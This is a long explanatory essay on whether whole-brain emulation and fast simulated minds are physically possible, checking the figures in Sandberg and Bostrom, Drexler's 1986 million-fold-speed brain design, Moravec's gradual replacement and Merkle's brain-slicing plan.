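# Whole-Brain Emulation and Fast Simulated Minds: The Arguments That They Are Possible

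## What brain emulation is and what a proof of possibility must show

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way to copy a particular brain into a computer model that behaves as the brain did. Engineers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it on a suitable machine. Popular writers often call this "uploading". Nobody has yet done it with a human brain.

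The idea of brain emulation predates digital computers. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells one at a time with synthetic parts. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, wrote the first careful technical analysis in 1989, and the roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the subject with his book *Mind Children*. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a workshop of neuroscientists, microscopists and computing specialists. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote up the results in *Whole Brain Emulation*, and most later writers have used its definitions.

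### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another. An emulator that runs an old console game on a laptop reproduces the console's processor and memory step by step, but it does not model the electric currents in the old chips, because the game does not depend on them.

Sandberg and Bostrom call a model a simulation if it has only some of a system's properties. An emulation is "a 1-to-1 model where all relevant properties of a system exist", so it reproduces the internal causes of the behaviour as well as the behaviour. They also give a stricter version. Let x(t) be the system's state at step t, I its input and O its output:

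x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system with rules F and G simulates this one if, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates this one if F is also the same rule as f, except for a one-to-one relabelling of states. This extra condition excludes a model that gets the right outputs through a cleverly chosen output rule G.

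No brain model could meet the strict definition for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two nearly identical copies soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that passes may behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original might have behaved.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent a plausible one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The online summary of their work, *Research Report* (2025), lists the minimum requirements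 for an emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses (the junctions between neurons), different cell types, at least a simple electrical model of each neuron, and time steps short enough to capture single nerve impulses. How faithfully such a model predicts the real brain is measured separately.

### Reading out, modelling, running

Every proposal has to accomplish three things. It must read out the brain, turn the data into a model, and run the model.

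Reading out means recording the structure finely enough to follow each connection. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, too thin for an ordinary light microscope to resolve. Turning the data into a model means tracing cells through the images, finding the synapses, and estimating how strong each one is and how each cell responds to input. This is hard because an electron microscope shows shape in great detail but hardly any chemistry. Running the model takes memory, processing power and fast links between processors. The model also needs some sort of body and surroundings. Eth, Foust and Whale count these as a fourth requirement in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (2013), while Sandberg and Bostrom treat them as part of running the model and expect them to need only a small fraction of the computing.

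Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently. They treat recording activity in living brains as a separate capability, because modellers need the recordings to set a model's parameters and then check its predictions.

None of these lists includes an understanding of how the brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that engineers need to know only the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, much as one can copy a program without knowing what it is for. If that assumption holds, emulation avoids the hardest problem in neuroscience. The three tasks are still separate, and a design for a very fast computer settles only the last.

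### The brain in numbers

Later estimates of speed and cost use the same few figures. Most of those below come from Sandberg and Bostrom, who also collected other people's estimates. The power figure is rounded from the 17 watts that *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) cites from recent neuroscience.

| Quantity | Working figure | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
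| Neurons | 10^11 | Some estimates use 10^10 |
| Synapses | 10^15 | Estimates go down to 10^13 |
| Impulses per neuron per second | 1 to 100 | A few estimates allow 1,000 |
| Fastest nerve signals | about 100 metres per second | About 1 millisecond to cross the brain |
| Power | about 20 watts | |

The synapse count matters most for estimating how much computing an emulation needs, because synapses outnumber everything else in most models. That count is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Arguments about fast minds depend most on signal speed. Light travels 300 kilometres in the millisecond that a nerve signal takes to cross the brain, so light is three million times faster than the nerve signal.

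### Measures of computing

FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, measures a computer's arithmetic speed. The simplest neuron model in Sandberg and Bostrom's comparison takes 5 operations for each millisecond of brain time, or 5,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents ion flow through the cell membrane, takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOPS. For 10^11 neurons, the totals are 5 × 10^14 and 1.2 × 10^17 FLOPS. Both leave out the synapses and the neurons' branches, and modelling the branches in detail would multiply the totals by another thousand to ten thousand. Published figures for "the computing power of the brain" vary so much largely because they are based on different models.

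The speedup factor is the time that passes for the emulated mind divided by the time that passes outside. At a factor of 1,000, a year passes for the emulation in just under nine hours of outside time. Brain models have often run far slower than real brains. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a network of 10^11 simple neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, and one second of activity took 50 days to simulate, a speedup factor of about one four-millionth. The program generated the network's connections at random as it ran, so this was a simulation rather than an emulation.

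More processors can raise the speedup factor, but only up to a limit. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) assumes that the computing power needed is proportional to speed, up to a ceiling set by how well a brain's work divides among processors. That ceiling depends on serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Suppose a computer has to add 1,024 numbers. One processor needs 1,023 additions in a row. With 512 processors, the computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds, but a million processors would still need ten. In a brain model, each moment depends on the moment before. If the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, a second of brain time has a serial depth of at least 10,000, and a speedup of 1,000 leaves 100 nanoseconds for each step, however large the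 machine.

Heat is a further constraint. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two different pasts into the same present, so the lost distinction has to pass into the motion of the surrounding atoms. A machine limited to the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second at this temperature. Cooling helps less than one might hope: as Sandberg points out, going from 300 kelvin down to 3 lowers the limit only a hundredfold, and the refrigeration itself uses energy.

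The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer need not erase at every step. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible input pairs, so the inputs cannot be recovered from an output of 0. A gate that flips one bit whenever a second bit is 1 loses no information, since applying it again restores the starting state. Reversible computing builds whole calculations from gates of this kind, and in principle it can release less than kT ln 2 of heat per operation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 engineering study that found the best reversible hardware then available still released about a hundred times the theoretical minimum.

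### Four meanings of "possible"

People who call brain emulation possible may mean that it breaks no law of physics, that a device of a specified design would do it, that people could build such a device, or that they will build it at a cost someone is willing to pay. Writers often shift from one of these claims to the next, though the evidence for each is different.

The brain is the best evidence that physics allows the computation. As Sandberg and Bostrom note, physical systems that do what brains do already exist. A working brain proves that about 1.4 litres of living tissue, using 20 watts, can carry out, at normal speed, whatever processing a human mind requires. It does not prove that other materials can do the same, or that the processing can run faster.

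Sandberg and Bostrom extend the conclusion to computers by relying on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can compute anything that a physical process computes. They add that the thesis, even if true, would not make the computation practicable. They answer the common objection that brains are analogue and computers digital by arguing that the brain's own noise drowns out very fine differences, so a model needs only a limited number of digits. Sandberg and Bostrom also find no evidence that brains are quantum computers, but the proposal shows how much the meanings of "possible" can differ. If each of the brain's roughly 10^16 microtubules (tiny protein tubes inside cells) held one quantum bit, an ordinary computer would need 2^(10^16) bits of memory to emulate them. No ordinary computer could ever run that emulation,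 though physics would permit it, perhaps on a quantum computer.

A proof of possibility is an argument that known physical law permits a device of a certain performance, whether or not anyone can yet make it. It needs a design for the device and calculations of how large the parts are, how fast they switch, how much heat they give off, and how often they fail. The engineer K. Eric Drexler's "exploratory engineering" consists of such arguments. Sandberg and Bostrom adopt a useful standard for them from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who asks designers to list every untested assumption along with experiments that could prove it wrong. For emulation, the most important assumption is usually about the model of the brain and not the computer, because showing that a computer can reach 10^18 FLOPS doesn't show that the model it runs is correct.

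The existence of brains does little to show that people could build an emulation, which is a question for experiment. Every brain grew from an embryo and acquired its contents by living, so nature offers no precedent for reading out an adult brain and rebuilding it in another material. The relevant evidence is success with small animals, and it is mixed. Zanichelli and colleagues count complete synapse-level maps of the nematode worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, while the largest such map of human tissue covers about a cubic millimetre. No one had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. In 2011 David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports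 that it was still open in 2025 and attributes this to a lack of data. Dalrymple gave up his own project in 2012, so the missed date is better evidence about effort and forecasting than about whether the simulation is possible.

Chirimuuta gives a more principled reason for doubt, based on what is feasible in practice rather than what is computable in principle. She argues that evolution would have favored exploiting the particular chemistry of living cells, because doing so saves energy and material. A digital computer, whose programs are meant to run on any suitable hardware, gives up those savings, so brain-like performance may need brain-like tissue. If she is right, emulation could be physically possible but require too much energy and material to be practical. That depends on the size of the penalty, which her qualitative argument does not establish. A thousandfold penalty would mainly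 mean a larger electricity bill, but a large enough one would rule out any device that could fit on a planet.

Predictions that people will build emulations rest on trends in cost and on guesses about motive. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping a neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. A map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion at $1 a neuron, and $10 trillion at the roughly $100 a neuron of recent zebrafish projects. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human emulation a matter of "when, not if", probably a few decades off. Sandberg had to assume that scientists can turn a scan into a working model, and he estimated a 50 per cent chance that emulation will arrive before 2064, if it ever arrives. Even with that assumption, computers never became powerful enough in 20 per cent of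 his simulated futures, and in 51 per cent when he used different historical data. Such a forecast cannot be evidence that emulation can be built, because it assumes so.

### Consciousness and identity

Most feasibility arguments leave open whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom list both among the possible successes but decline to examine them. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave them out.

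They can do this because their claims are about what the model does and how it does it internally, which stay the same whether or not the model feels anything. In Sandberg and Bostrom's view, even an emulation that could do a human job requires no strong assumption about the nature of mind. A conscious one requires multiple realizability, the thesis that systems made of different physical materials can have the same mental states.

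The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, agrees that emulation could succeed without preserving anyone's identity, for instance as a route to artificial intelligence. He is less sure that a wiring diagram captures everything in a mind. He argues that a belief may be whatever plays the role of a belief, but that it is harder to say the same of the experience of seeing green.

The same question arises for the speedup factor, which is defined in terms of time as the emulated mind experiences it. An engineer can take this to mean the amount of brain activity the model simulates, but that reading is not enough for someone who hopes to survive as an emulation or wants to count the years a fast mind lives.

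## Drexler's 1986 design for a brain a million times faster

Three years before Merkle's analysis, *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) described a brain-like machine that would think a million times faster than a person. The book is a popular account of molecular manufacturing, centered on the "assembler", a proposed molecular machine that would build other structures from simpler chemical parts. The artificial brain takes up a few pages of chapter 5. Most of the arithmetic is in the endnotes, which Drexler reprinted in the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006).

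In a conversation written up by Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, Drexler said the book met a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical study. The book's figures are rough, but he gave enough of them for a reader to check.

### Copying instead of programming

Chapter 5 is mostly about software that does engineering design. Drexler expected such software to speed up every other technology, and he wanted to know how fast it could become. He was confident about the hardware but less so about the programs. He wrote that thoughtful engineers had solid reasons, decades before Sputnik, to believe that rockets could reach the Moon, but that nobody had comparable reasons for confidence about programming a mind. That would take new science, which put it "beyond firm projection". In 2006 he added that machine intelligence still needed new ideas.

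Drexler proposed to avoid the problem by copying a brain. Neurobiologists would study the brain cell by cell, and engineers would build artificial neurons and connect them in the same pattern. He called this neural simulation. It is close to what later writers call emulation, though he wanted capable machines and not the survival of a particular person. He wrote that the approach "seems guaranteed to work" because it needs no new insight into the nature of thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that nobody could program a digital computer to do everything a human intellect does. Drexler replied that a machine that imitates neurons works at a level where Dreyfus's arguments do not apply.

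He supported this step by comparison with photocopiers, which reproduce pages without reading them, and compilers, which translate programs from one computer language into another without understanding how the programs work.

The photocopier is the weaker comparison because a copied brain has to run by itself, whereas a photocopy relies on a human reader to understand it. The copier's designers also know in advance that the reader needs dark and light marks at a certain fineness, while the designers of a copied brain have to find out which features matter. A photocopied banknote can look perfect and still be worthless, because the copier does not reproduce the watermark or the paper.

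A compiler is a closer comparison, because its output has to run. But people invented the languages it translates, so whoever writes a compiler can look up every rule. Some languages round −7 ÷ 2 up to −3 and others round it down to −4, and a compiler that gets this one rule wrong can turn a correct program into one that usually works but occasionally fails for no visible reason. Biologists, however, have to infer the rules for neurons from experiments on cells, without knowing when the list is complete.

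Drexler did not deny this. He wrote that engineers would build the artificial neurons "after learning how neurons work", and neurons seemed to him simple enough for people to understand and imitate. So the comparison supports the claim that copying replaces a problem about thought with a problem about cells, but it does not guarantee that copying will work. Replacing the problem is still progress, because a biologist can test a model of a cell against the cell itself. Drexler added that if engineers make all the parts right, including the way they mesh, the whole will be right too. Few people would dispute that, but it does not explain how the engineers would know they had made the parts right. If the finished copy has seizures, or does nothing at all, people who do not understand its higher-level organisation will struggle to find which of a quadrillion parts is at fault.

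A complete wiring diagram of the nematode worm's nervous system has not been enough to simulate the worm. *Living Together* (2017), a comparison of human and machine intelligence, describes the same difficulty with the human brain. The world's fifty fastest supercomputers together had roughly the power that one estimate required for a full simulation, yet nobody could run one, "because we have not solved the modelling problem". Drexler could agree if this means that we lack a model of cells, but he would disagree if it means that we lack a theory of thought. The worm suggests that ignorance about cells alone can delay simulation for decades.

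Copying brains has also lost part of its original purpose. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) argues that brain emulation makes sense if nobody can find another way to build AI, or if someone wants to copy particular brains. Machine learning has since provided another way. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, concludes that emulations, if they ever come, will probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence. Copying, which Drexler thought safe to project, now looks slower than building AI by other means, which he thought nobody could project.

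Drexler applied his speed estimate to any AI whose hardware has a brain-like structure, whether engineers copied that structure or evolved programs to run on it.

### The speed estimate

Drexler compared synapses with switches, and nerve fibres with wires. A synapse responds in about a thousandth of a second. An experimental transistor from 1984 switched in slightly over 12 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), about 80 million times faster, which he rounded to a hundred million. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel a million times faster, at about a third of the speed of light. A brain-like device has to both switch and transmit, so the smaller of the two speedups limits it, which gives the figure of a million.

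The million-fold speedup assumes that signals travel equal distances, and a smaller device would be faster still. Drexler treated the brain as a box ten centimetres wide, which the fastest nerve signals cross in a millisecond. An electronic signal would cross a one-centimetre cube in a tenth of a nanosecond, ten million times sooner. The 12-picosecond switches would still be fast enough, since they could switch about eight times during each crossing.

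The doubtful number is the speed of the electronic signal. Signals approach the speed of light only in low-resistance wires, and Drexler's endnotes specify wires less than a hundredth of a micron thick (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). One centimetre of copper wire that thin has a resistance of about two million ohms. With the capacitance typical of wiring on a chip, the far end takes close to a microsecond to respond. For signals crossing the whole cube, this reduces the speedup from ten million to about a thousand.

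The delay is far smaller on short connections, because it grows with the square of the length. A connection a tenth of a millimetre long has a delay of under a tenth of a nanosecond. Engineers could use thicker wires or amplifiers on the long routes, as chip designers do. Drexler did not allow for these when he calculated the size, so a real device would have to be larger or slower than his cube.

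### A brain in a cubic centimetre

Drexler pointed out that a synapse is more than a switch, because it changes its response to signals by changing its structure. Synapses also form and disappear over time, and the brain learns through all these changes. He therefore divided the work between fast and slow parts. Nanoelectronic wires and switches would carry the signals. A nanocomputer beside each switch would monitor local activity and direct molecular machinery to adjust the switch, or assemblers to rebuild it. These nanocomputers would be mechanical, with parts a few nanometres across, and Drexler later designed computers of this kind in much more detail. Rods of carbyne, a form of carbon made of single chains of atoms, would pass messages between the nanocomputers to imitate the brain's slower chemical signals.

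The endnotes give these allowances:

| Part | Volume | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 nanocomputers | 0.3 cm³ | One per synapse, each 0.0003 cubic microns and equivalent to a 1980s microprocessor |
| Memory | 0.3 cm³ | 3.7 kilobytes of fast memory and 275 kilobytes of tape for each nanocomputer |
| Wires | at most 0.01 cm³ | A hundred times thinner than the brain's fibres, and shorter |
| Switches | no separate figure | Shrunk by about the same factor as the wires |
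| Assemblers and other molecular machines | "comparatively little" | No calculation |

The total is a little over 0.6 cubic centimetres, and the arithmetic is correct. Shrinking a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres ten-thousandfold in cross-section and about tenfold in length gives 0.01 cubic centimetres for the wires. The missing figure for assemblers can be estimated from Drexler's description of an advanced assembler with a million atoms and up to ten thousand moving parts, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). At the density of diamond, a quadrillion of these would occupy less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre. Drexler's figure of 10^15 synapses is also at the high end of the estimates.

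The tape memory is the most ambitious part of the design. To fit 275 kilobytes into its share of the space, each bit can take up only a fifteenth of a cubic nanometre, about the volume of a dozen atoms in diamond. That leaves almost no room for the machinery that reads the tape. But the design could work without most of the tape memory, because the fast memory alone would hold about 900 numbers for each synapse, and simple synapse models use only a handful.

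In 1986 nobody knew whether 900 numbers were enough, and there is still little evidence. Zanichelli and colleagues found far less research on the computing needs of synapse models than on those of neuron models, although synapses often account for most of the computation. Drexler wrote that fast neural simulation would be possible even if every synapse needed a controller as complex as a microprocessor. That is a good answer to the objection that synapses are too complicated for the hardware, but researchers still have to work out what the microprocessors should compute.

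### Cooling the sapphire block

Drexler thought that only cooling might hold such machines to lower average speeds. If the one-centimetre cube ran ten million times faster than a brain and used the same energy per operation as a brain, it would give off about 150 megawatts of heat. His worked example was a slower, larger machine, a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that runs a million times faster than a brain. Circuits line its cooling channels. Water enters at the top through a high-pressure pipe as wide as the mug and drains through a similar pipe at the bottom. Cables supply 15 megawatts of electricity, and optical fibres carry as much data as a million television channels.

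He gave the flow as three tons of boiling-hot water a minute. Three metric tons a minute is 50 kilograms a second, and it takes about 4,200 joules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. The rise in temperature is therefore

15,000,000 / (50 × 4,200) ≈ 71 °C

Water that goes in at just under 30 °C comes out at about 100 °C, as Drexler said. It would flow through a pipe eight centimetres wide at about ten metres per second, which is fast but not extraordinary.

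So the water can carry the heat away, but Drexler did not calculate how the heat would get into the water. A half-litre block that gives off 15 megawatts releases 30 kilowatts in every cubic centimetre, so the channels would have to be very narrow and very close together. He called the bolted-on pipe "a somewhat silly image", because assemblers could make better connectors than bolts and better cooling systems than flowing water. He used familiar plumbing because a fully futuristic machine might have sounded like a prediction of what people will build, when he meant only to describe what they could build.

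Drexler wrote that the machine would do a year of an engineer's eight-hour days every ten seconds. At a millionfold speedup, ten seconds is equivalent to ten million seconds of thought, or 2,778 hours. That makes 347 eight-hour days, so he was right to within about 5 per cent, provided the machine works without rest.

He reached 15 megawatts by assuming that a machine working a million times as fast as a 15-watt brain would dissipate a million times as much heat, so that each operation uses the same energy as it does in the brain. A later remark in the chapter, that a large power plant could run ten thousand minds at ten thousand times human speed, also assumes 15 watts for a mind at human speed, which gives a total of 1.5 gigawatts. The same plant could run a hundred of the sapphire blocks, since at a fixed energy per operation, running a mind a hundred times faster takes as much power as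 running a hundred times as many minds.

Drexler gave two reasons why the assumption might be pessimistic. The first is that copper conducts about 40 million times better than a neuron does. Charging a wire to a given voltage in a millionth of the time takes a million times the current. Resistive heating grows with the square of the current, a factor of 10^12, but copper's higher conductivity reduces the increase to 25,000-fold, well below the millionfold increase he had allowed. This applies to wires as thick as nerve fibres. Wires a hundred times thinner have ten thousand times the resistance per metre, which more than cancels the saving unless they also need much less charge. Drexler did note that their capacitance could be far lower than the brain's.

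His other reason concerns the speed and energy use of switches. According to a review by the physicist Charles Bennett that Drexler cited, a nerve impulse dissipates over a billion electron-volts. At one impulse per second in each of 10^11 neurons, that comes to 16 watts, close to what a brain uses. Drexler calculated that an electrostatic relay, a tiny mechanical switch, could operate in under a nanosecond for less than 100 electron-volts. That is about a ten-millionth of the energy of a nerve impulse, but each impulse serves about ten thousand synapses, so the relay is roughly a thousand times more efficient per synapse. It would still use several thousand times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, so that limit does not rule it out.

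Neither calculation includes the nanocomputers. If 10^15 of them shared the whole 15 megawatts, each would get about 90 electron-volts per nanosecond, which is a subjective millisecond for the machine. That is enough energy for roughly one relay operation per subjective millisecond, or a thousand per subjective second, and a microprocessor may need a thousand to carry out a single instruction. The nanocomputers would therefore have to do very little, handling only changes that take seconds or hours in a brain, or else use switches far more efficient than the relays. Drexler did not estimate how much computing each synapse needs. His 15 megawatts is a reasonable figure for the signalling, but learning would require additional power.

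### Rewiring at the same speed

Learning has to speed up along with signalling. Otherwise the machine would think for what felt like years and remember little of it. If a brain takes an hour to rebuild a connection, the machine must do it in 3.6 milliseconds.

Drexler expected molecular manipulators to make a million motions per second, or 3,600 in a subjective hour. If each motion places one atom, this is far too slow to grow new wiring. A copper wire a hundredth of a micron thick contains nearly 7,000 atoms per nanometre of length, so a manipulator could extend it by about half a nanometre in a subjective hour, and a micron of new wire would take 11 subjective weeks.

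The builders could get round this by installing spare wires in advance, so that a manipulator could make a connection by moving one finished part. A nanocomputer could also change the strength of a connection by changing a number in its memory, without moving any atoms in the wiring. Drexler answered that brains are slow at this too, since they adjust synapses quickly but rebuild them entirely only over longer periods. Still, the more the machine stores its learning as numbers, the more it resembles an ordinary computer running a brain model, and the less useful the speed of a bare electronic switch is for estimating how fast it can think.

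By 2006 Drexler had given up one of the book's best-known ideas, tiny self-replicating machines, because he thought desktop-sized factories would be simpler and more efficient. The artificial brain does not depend on that idea, since the machines beside each synapse never had to replicate. It still needs a quadrillion sets of working molecular tools inside a running computer, which nobody has built.

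### Waiting for experiments

Drexler agreed that waiting for experiments would slow a machine that thinks a million times faster than a human engineer, "but not so much as one might expect". Engineers run many experiments today because materials made in bulk are unpredictable. For example, tiny cracks weaken a metal, and the details of processing determine where the cracks form. Assemblers would make objects to precise specifications, so designers could calculate more and test less. Assemblers would also build microscopic apparatus in minutes, and it would be easy to run a million ordinary experiments at once.

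One minute outside is almost two years for the machine, so it waits nine and a half subjective years for the result of an experiment that takes five minutes to set up and run. Twenty such experiments, each planned from the result of the one before, take an hour and forty minutes, or 190 subjective years. Running a million experiments at once does not shorten this sequence, although a machine with years to think between results could plan each batch very thoroughly.

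Precise construction also helps less when the unknown is how nature behaves rather than the state of the workpiece. Drexler allowed for this case but expected it to be rare. It may be rare in gear design, but someone who tests a drug has to wait for the patients' bodies to respond, however precisely a machine made the pills. If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online companion to a book on superintelligence, later made a similar concession. It describes machine minds that run on existing hardware and think at least 10,000 times faster than people, but still spend some time on physical tests.

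This kind of waiting makes the exact speedup less important than it seems. Suppose a project needs ten years of thought and a month of unavoidable waiting. At a thousandfold speedup the thinking takes less than four days, and at a millionfold it takes about five minutes. The extra factor of a thousand cuts the project from 34 days to 30.

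## Ways to read out a brain: slicing, molecular machines and gradual replacement

Building Drexler's fast brain would require a pattern of connections to copy, and getting one means tracing fibres as thin as 50 nanometres through more than a litre of soft tissue. Within three years of *Engines of Creation*, Hans Moravec and Ralph Merkle had each described a way to do this. Moravec's robot surgeon operates on a patient who is awake, while Merkle's machines cut a dead brain into slices. Other proposals use molecular machines, either to take a preserved brain apart or to record from inside a living one.

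### Replacing the brain layer by layer

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, describes the procedure as a story. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull and lays a hand on the brain. Microscopic instruments on the hand scan the top few millimetres. Magnetic resonance maps the chemistry in three dimensions, and tiny antennas pick up the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how human brains are built to write a program that models the top layer. A computer beside the patient runs the program on the same inputs the tissue receives, and the surgeon adjusts the program until its signals match the tissue's almost perfectly.

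The patient then gets a button that makes electrodes in the hand override the neighbouring neurons, so that those neurons respond to the program instead of to the tissue. The patient should notice no difference. If all is well, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the redundant cells and lowers the hand a fraction of a millimetre to start on the next layer. When the hand reaches the brainstem, the skull is empty. The program no longer has to keep pace with living tissue, so the patient can speed it up a thousandfold.

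In another version, from Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons, using tiny relays to switch between each clump and its model. A brain of 10^11 neurons has a billion such clumps. Replacing one a minute would take 1,900 years, and finishing in a day would mean replacing more than 11,000 a second, far too fast for anyone to test them with a button. Replacing the brain in layers is more practical. A brain seven centimetres high has 140 layers half a millimetre thick, and at ten minutes a layer the work takes about a day. But each press of the button then tests about 700 million neurons together.

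The test is also limited, because it covers only what the tissue is doing at the time. If a layer helps store the patient's knowledge of Portuguese, ten minutes of conversation in English will not reveal that the program has lost it. The surgeon would have to reproduce such knowledge from the structural scan, so the scan needs to show individual synapses.

Moravec's choice of magnetic resonance was reasonable for its time. Merkle (1989), in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, reported that the method had imaged a single cell at a resolution of 10 microns and that no theoretical limit was yet known. By 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom could cite a limit of about 7.7 microns in living tissue, below which the movement of water molecules during the measurement blurs the image. One experiment had reached 3.3 microns by using very small coils and strong magnetic gradients, but it took 30 hours.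 A hand resting on the brain could also use small coils, but the picture would still be more than 600 times too coarse. The brain also moves, and in cats each heartbeat shifts the tissue by 110 to 266 microns and each breath by up to 950. X-rays can show finer detail, but the necessary dose kills the cells.

No one can yet record all of a brain's nerve impulses either. Zanichelli and colleagues found that probes fast enough to detect single impulses record from only a sparse sample of neurons. Optical methods cover many more cells, but they typically take 1 to 30 images a second and cannot image deep into the brain.

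Sandberg and Bostrom thought gradual replacement was unlikely to be the first route to emulation. The equipment has to scan a living brain and also stand in for its missing parts, through connections finer than a micron, without interrupting the brain's activity. Anyone who could build that could more easily take apart a dead brain. People might still prefer the gradual method later because it seems to keep the patient's consciousness unbroken. The philosopher John Searle, however, has argued that experience would fade as the replacement went on.

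Moravec also offered methods for the squeamish. In one, a person wears a computer for most of their life while it learns to imitate them, and after their death it takes over in a mechanical body. Sandberg and Bostrom replied that a brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, while a lifetime's recording of what someone sees, hears and does comes to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. That is less than two bits per synapse, and the recording would also have to specify which neurons each synapse joins. So the computer could not reconstruct the person's brain, though it might imitate them well.

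### Slicing a dead brain

In a study written at Xerox, Merkle asked whether every connection in a human brain could be mapped within the budget of a large scientific project, which he put at about a billion dollars. He allowed for ordinary improvements in equipment over the next 10 to 20 years but excluded nanotechnology.

He began with the thinnest fibres, which he took to be 100 nanometres across. In a slice, the stained membrane of such a fibre appears as a small ring. Merkle reasoned that a ring is easy to recognise if its line is a tenth as thick as the ring is wide, which requires a resolution of 10 nanometres. The number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in a brain is then

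1,350 cm³ / (10 nm)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10^21

Machines would cut the brain into 70,000 slices, each a micron thick and about 14 by 18 centimetres. The largest slices of that thickness at the time measured 12 by 16 millimetres. Merkle suggested that if large blocks of tissue bent under the knife, the machines could support them right up to the blade, as a delicatessen meat slicer does. Since each slice would be a hundred times thicker than the smallest detail, microscopes would view it from about 300 angles, and computers would reconstruct its interior as a CT scanner does.

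He worked out the number of microscopes from the number of electrons needed. A count of N electrons has a random error of about √N, so to measure brightness to one part in 128, a microscope must send 128², or about 16,000, electrons through each point in each view. Doing this for a whole brain in three years takes a combined beam of a tenth of an ampere. With the beams then available, a thousand microscopes could supply that current. At $500,000 each, they would use half the budget.

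The raw images would come to about 10^22 bits, too many to keep. Merkle proposed to analyse them as they arrived and save only a "stick figure" of each neuron, with about 100 bits for each synapse. For 10^15 synapses that makes 10^17 bits, or 12.5 petabytes, which would have fitted on optical tape costing less than $100 million. The analysis would have cost far more. He allowed 10,000 operations per voxel, which would have cost $340 billion in 1989, but he expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold each decade, bringing the cost to $34 million after 20 years. He was right to rely on computers, since a machine that does 10^18 operations a second, as the largest supercomputers now do, could finish the job in about five months.

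Sandberg and Bostrom's plan uses much thinner slices, so the microscopes need not tilt them.

| | Merkle, 1989 | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel | 10 × 10 × 10 nm | 5 × 5 × 50 nm |
| Slice thickness | 1,000 nm | 50 nm |
| Voxels in a brain | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Part imaged in full detail | all | one-tenth |
| Microscopes | 1,000 | 1,000, with 1,000 beams each |
| Imaging time | 3 years | under 4 years |

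The voxel counts are similar because the two shapes have nearly the same volume. At one byte per voxel, either plan produces more than a zettabyte (10^21 bytes) of images.

A prototype at Harvard had already automated the cutting by turning a block of tissue against a diamond knife and collecting the slices on a long tape. At its demonstrated speed, it could have cut ten cubic millimetres in about three months. At ten times that speed, 1,000 such machines would take three and a half years to cut a human brain. Because the tape keeps the slices, researchers can survey them coarsely and go back for fine detail only where they need it. Other machines destroy each layer after imaging it, so they have to record everything at full resolution the first time.

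Merkle was much too optimistic about the speed of microscopes. To meet his schedule, each had to record about 40 billion image points a second. The scanning microscopes of 2008 recorded about a million, and the thousand-beam instruments that Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to see within ten years would have reached only a billion. Merkle's plan used microscopes that capture a whole view at once, but these were only slightly faster in practice. With a million points a second from each of his thousand microscopes, the project would have taken over 100,000 years. This mistake affects the project's cost and date, but not its physical possibility, since laboratories already cut and image small pieces of brain at the necessary resolution.

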